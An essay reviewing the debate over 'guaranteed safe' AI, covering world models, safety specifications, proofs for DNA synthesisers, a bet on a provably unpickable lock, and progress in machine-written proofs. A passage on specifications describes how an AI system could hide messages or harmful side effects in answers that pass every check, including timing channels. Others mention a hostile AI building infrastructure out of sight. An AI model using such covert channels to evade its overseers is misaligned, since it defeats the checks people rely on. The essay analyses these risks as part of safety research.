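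Dickson also wrote that most advocates hoped to guarantee failure rates of 0%. In a comment, Martinez Suñe replied that the position paper doesn't rely on this, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because a one-in-a-million limit on that probability is also a statement about the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues had expected the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that a model can include uncertainty, that an AI system can carry out a dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for planning, and that every other safety method also makes assumptions about the world.

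In January 2025, Nora Ammann developed the point about uncertainty in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, even if it leaves much unspecified. For example, it might imply only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value. Engineers don't need complete starting data for such a model, so Ammann has a good answer to the argument from brain mapping, which assumes that a safety proof requires exact predictions.

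But the range has to be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a machine becomes dangerous above 60 degrees. If engineers can be sure only that it stays below 70, they can't prove it safe, and a gatekeeper would have to stop it even if it never gets past 45. Ranges also tend to widen as a calculation gets longer. Steve Omohundro gave a simple example in August 2024, in the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, his post with Ben Goldhaber. x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two x's as separate ranges will conclude only that the answer is between −1 and 1. Better programs keep track of how the values are related, but another commenter pointed out that tracking every such relationship in a large network would take exponentially more time.

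Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, pressed this criticism hardest. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called it "risible" to claim that a model could be both sound and informative enough for this purpose. This seems too strong for simple machinery. A car's stopping distance, for example, is a sound and useful bound if the brakes work as assumed. But nobody has shown that he is wrong about a power grid in a storm.

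One of Ammann's own examples, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, illustrates the difficulty. The hardest part to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody certified a limit on the approximation's error, which a guarantee would require. Ammann acknowledges this and would have a monitor compare the model with the real table.

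The argument that dangerous plans need a predictable world is the least convincing of the three. It does rule out a purely chaotic world, but an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to limit the risk of every plan it approves. Someone who can try a hundred independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds, even though each plan's outcome was hard to predict. Accidents can also happen without a plan. And an AI system might predict the world with a neural network that no human can read, which wouldn't help people who insist on a model they understand.

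In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complained that the approach only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Every safety method makes assumptions, and Ammann replied that this one makes them explicit, so other people can look for mistakes. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the approach merely because a model isn't the world, but it doesn't show that building such models is the best use of people's time.

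Hatfield-Dodds also objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The objection fails because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and monitoring is meant to detect when it isn't.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro tried to answer Dickson's objection by arguing that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers' models are grounded in it. One reader offered to bet against this at high odds, and another agreed with Omohundro. More usefully, the first reader doubted that even an expert who knew the fundamental theory perfectly, but had never seen water freeze, could work out in detail how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and they choose them partly by experiment. So even if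 the fundamental laws are complete, people would still have to build and test most of a world model piece by piece.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted proofs that an AI would keep its goal when it rewrote itself. He and Nate Soares now reject waiting for a proof that a superintelligence will be good. On the website of their 2025 book, the page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No" and adds that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Dickson made the same objection about much less powerful machines.

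### What a safe DNA synthesiser would prove

Both sides repeatedly discussed machines that make DNA to order, often with different proofs in mind. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds said would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in early 2025 that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. He said a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine could make only those.

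The critics' reading had some basis, because Tegmark and Omohundro's story about a terrorist group included a program that had to prove its designs safe for people. But a comment on Dickson's essay quoted a much narrower proposal, for synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a third version, from Ammann, people prove only that a virus can't get into human cells.

| What people would prove | What they would need | What could still go wrong |
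|---|---|---|
| No sequence the machine makes can harm anyone | A model of what any sequence does to a human body | Nobody knows how to build the model |
| No virus it makes can enter human cells | A model of how viral proteins interact with proteins on the surface of human cells | The sequence does harm in some other way |
| It never makes certain known pathogens | A list of pathogens and a machine that resists tampering | Someone orders a pathogen that isn't on the list |
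| It makes only approved sequences | A list from a biosafety board and a machine that resists tampering | The board approves something dangerous |

Ammann's version avoids simulating a whole body. For each pair of one viral protein and one human cell-surface protein, people would model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If a virus had ten proteins and human cells had 5,000 different surface proteins, there would be 50,000 pairs to check. That is a lot of chemistry to model, but far less than simulating trillions of cells over several years.

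However, Dickson had already mentioned that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. A test of whether a virus can enter a cell by itself wouldn't catch this. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. To block fewer of them, Ammann wants to develop an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein and refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody is possible. She grants that all this is beyond current capabilities.

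Engineers could probably build Omohundro's version soonest, because its proof doesn't involve any biology. The board has to judge the biology instead, and researchers can't order anything new until it does.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect model, people would still have to say what counts as harm. Dickson used the example of a chatbot that must not misinform anyone. A real photograph can be very misleading if someone presents it as showing a different event, so truth isn't enough. The chatbot's developers also can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they don't know whose mind to model.

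Ammann conceded that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well and where chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes. This is a large concession, because many people use AI by talking to it.

Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that supporters limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether it is feasible, but appeal to the need for rigorous guarantees about current or near-future AI in general when they discuss why it matters. He admitted that different people often make the two arguments. I still think this is his best criticism, because the systems that most need a guarantee are mostly ones for which no one can write a specification.

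Specifications are difficult even when everything involved is software. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explained that a program could come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program's innocent-looking messages won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. In 2023, readers had already raised this difficulty about davidad's plan.

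Ammann's main reply is that a specification can define the states a system must never enter without capturing everything people value. Engineers can describe the system's task separately. With a trusted backup like the one in davidad's thesis, they may only need to prove that the backup could still take over safely. AI systems could also search for gaps in the specification. Because the specification is explicit, outsiders can criticise it, whereas nobody quite knows how a list of written principles affects a chatbot's behavior.

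This works well for a grid, where engineers can name the states they want to avoid and know how to get back from nearby ones. It doesn't help with the database server, because the programmer has no list of bad states and no backup for other people's computers. Hatfield-Dodds suggested the harder exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Nobody in that discussion attempted it.

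An AI system could also hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then either give that answer or refuse, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, each choice could convey ten bits, and a hundred choices could convey a thousand. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, she would limit how much information the system's choices could convey.

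Few valuable tasks have a single correct answer. A list of different numbers has only one sorted order, but a factory can be designed in many ways. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the rule would cover, and how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology to go with it. Another worked out that people following the rule would have to decide how many bits a person can safely receive from a hostile AI, limit how often they use it, and stop it from sending extra information through its response time. Nobody knows the safe number of bits, and a thousand in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand in a year.

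### A bet on a lock

In the post from 10 August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro listed fourteen projects that would help, including a library of reusable safety specifications, a formal model of mechanical engineering, sensors that reveal tampering, and a provably unpickable mechanical lock. They thought people should mostly prepare for future AI tools instead of building large systems with the tools of 2024, because a job that took a software team a year might take an AI system an afternoon two years later.

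Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He expected that nobody would try to build it, or that the attempt would fail in the design, in the factory or in the hands of a lockpicker. He offered to bet up to $10,000 of his own money at odds of 10 to 1. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying these projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, with $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, on these terms:

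- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has formally verified a design for a mechanical lock, if the proof doesn't show that mechanical picking is impossible, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
- The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys that are secure against picking, and lockpickers can study it in advance.
- If such a lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds.
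- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether the locks were ever in production, each of them gives half his stake to charity.
- A member of the team that runs LessWrong settles any dispute.

Goldhaber gains on average if his chance of winning is above about 9% (1 in 11), if we ignore the charity clause. He later told Hatfield-Dodds that his estimate had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project involving physical devices to start within six months, but none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI progress alone might do. The first deadline is almost three months away, and no lock that meets the terms appears to exist.

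If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build the lock, that will be some evidence about the approach's prospects. Two of the seventeen authors proposed this small and fairly cheap demonstration, and nobody will have taken it up in more than two years. The result will show little about whether such a lock is possible, and nothing about the mathematics.

The lock example also shows why specifications are hard to write. One reader asked whether an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro thought designers could defend even against that. In today's locks, the part that senses the key also checks whether it is correct, which lockpickers exploit. He would use separate parts for sensing and checking, so that nothing a picker can touch reveals the correct pattern. The proof would still cover only the kinds of attack included in the definition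 of picking.

### Machine-written proofs

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help people find proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before superintelligence arrived, by which time it would be too late. He argued that an AI system as good as a human expert wouldn't be enough, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems.

That argument is weak where thinking time limits progress, because a million copies of such a system could do a million hours of expert work in an hour. The argument is stronger where people have to run experiments or scan brains, because adding copies doesn't speed up equipment such as microscopes.

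Machine-written proofs have since improved quickly. When Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote their post, many researchers in the field expected AI to prove theorems as well as human PhDs in about two years. In January 2025, Ammann reported that the success rate on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. *Asking the Right Question*, an article from April 2026, cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Amazon's cloud division also uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for writing access rules.

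In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk FAR.AI published in November 2025, Max Tegmark reported that success rates for automatic software verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to produce formally verified code succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team was using the method on the messaging app Signal.

The supporters' forecasts about proofs have held up well. But Dickson had largely granted this in advance, and he objected to the steps that come before the proof. In mathematics, someone has already stated the theorem and everyone accepts the axioms, so a correct proof settles the question. To verify that an AI system will run a grid safely, people first have to write down how the grid behaves and what counts as safe, and a correct proof can't show that they got either right.

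The two tasks also differ in how an AI system can learn them. A system can practise writing proofs on millions of problems because a proof checker can check each attempt within seconds. A model of how a grid behaves in a very rare storm may not get a real test for decades. Better provers can help by finding contradictions in the model and working out its surprising consequences, but they can't provide observations of the storm itself.

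In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds also argued that verification tools can't usefully handle even a small language model, which has a few billion numerical settings. He added that computers round numbers, so a proof that treats the settings as exact may not apply to the program that actually runs. Ammann largely agreed that verifying large networks is out of reach, but replied that it isn't necessary. Omohundro also said it was unnecessary, because a gatekeeper would check only the network's solution and its accompanying proof.

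This is a good answer when the solution is a program or a short plan. It fits less well with davidad's 2024 thesis, in which developers would train a frontier model to control a grid and then certify the controller. They would have to verify a neural network unless they relied on the backup and checked each action at run time. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post thought that demanding a proof for every potentially dangerous use of AI would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification.

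Ammann aims the approach at AI systems powerful enough to help people cause large-scale harm, but not to discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone. If AI progress is fast, systems may pass through that range before anyone has built the models. One commenter in 2024 estimated that rebuilding society's infrastructure with proofs would take the equivalent of a 5-to-10-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance, because people would have to change their habits and replace physical equipment. Omohundro expected AI to do most of the work.

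Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario in which a group adapted Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to write verified software, the model spread widely, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared. Nothing like that has happened, although AI systems did become good enough at proofs to make parts of the plan realistic. This suggests that the people in that discussion were right to worry about the other changes the plan requires.

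### Would developers use it?

Hatfield-Dodds doubted that explicit, verified software could match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He expected some people to keep using unverified systems, so someone would still have to deal with the risks. He also thought it would be hard to keep AI as only a tool. Once a company releases a system that answers questions, a user can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it which action to take next and have a robot carry out the answer.

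Omohundro agreed that turning a tool into an agent was easy and considered this a reason for his approach. If anyone can do it, laboratories, data centres and other likely targets need protection that doesn't depend on how people use their own AI systems. This answer works for targets that can install such protection, but another reader pointed out that a hostile AI system could also build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro acknowledged that this problem was potentially huge.

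Dickson objected that customers can check a safety proof but not whether it describes the product they receive. If a company sells a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make smallpox, the machine might still have a defect or a secret back door. With a chatbot, the customer can't even see the machine. Dickson concluded that outsiders would need continuous access to the hardware, source code and designs, and that AI companies were unlikely to grant it.

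Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware to protect it. People could also verify some facts without learning anything else. For example, a company might prove that it trained a model with no more than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model. This seems to be one of the more promising uses, since rivals could agree on what to prove without first agreeing on a model of society. But a digital signature can't show that a factory built the chip correctly, so the inspections Dickson demands would still be necessary.

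She also argues that the costs would fall over time, because developers could reuse a world model and a specification with each new AI system. Reuse would help more with a grid, which changes slowly, than with a new product in a new market, where the first company to build a world model would pay for work that everyone else could use.

In January 2025, Ammann understood the leading AI companies' safety plans to contain no concrete measures for systems at the level she was concerned with. The companies hoped to know more by the time such systems arrived, and some had promised to pause if they didn't. She thought guaranteed safe AI could fill this gap. No leading company is publicly known to require a formal verifier's approval before its most capable models act.

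Governments could instead require developers to provide safety guarantees. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making artificial general intelligence illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as is the case for selling drugs. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage within one country but not between countries, and ARIA has since concluded that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

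Omohundro suspected in 2024 that the big changes would come only after AI caused disasters, so he and Goldhaber wanted detailed plans ready for when people demanded action. They also justified the approach by saying that a pause in AI development wouldn't last. One reader objected that even a temporary pause can help. Another couldn't see how the plan could replace a pause when it left out dangers such as AI-created bioweapons. Omohundro, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, answered the question about bioweapons by saying that the modest early projects were a first stage. He added that a pause would be worthwhile only if people used the extra time, and that they should use it to make provable safety work.

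### Verified software without the world model

By 2025 supporters and critics had moved closer together on software. Dickson had always expected code verification to be worthwhile for the AI systems that may soon run power plants and water treatment facilities. Hatfield-Dodds declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper but supports the research as one part of a varied portfolio. He would love to see software security improve, though he wouldn't call that an AI safety agenda. Another commenter argued that it is one, because a safe AI system doesn't help much if a hostile government can steal a copy and use it for something else.

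*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, takes a similar position from the supporters' side. A proof assures people that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The post recommends using proofs to strengthen infrastructure such as SSH, the protocol for logging in securely to remote computers. One researcher who works on containing untrusted AI had told the post's author that his survival plan relied heavily on SSH. A verified module would still be only one of several imperfect layers, far short of a guarantee that an AI system is safe. In a comment on Ammann's reply, another supporter had already suggested that "guaranteed safe" was the wrong name if people saw the whole approach this way.

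Interest in the narrower use has spread beyond AI safety. Willison's *Prediction* (December 2025) relayed a forecast by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream programming. Kleppmann argued that AI-written code needs stronger checks and that AI makes the difficult verification tools easier to use. *Asking the Right Question* recommends the same division of labour for supervising AI, with a person reading the short statement of what is proved and a computer checking the long proof. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (June 2026) opened a public discussion of a study on whether formal methods could secure the computing systems that AI runs on.

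A US government laboratory has taken up something closer to the original idea. In August 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) asked experts how formal methods could put guaranteed limits on AI systems in national security and critical infrastructure. The organisers wanted action plans with named people responsible for them. They wrote that formal methods can "potentially" provide these guarantees, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports for any system that acts in the physical world.
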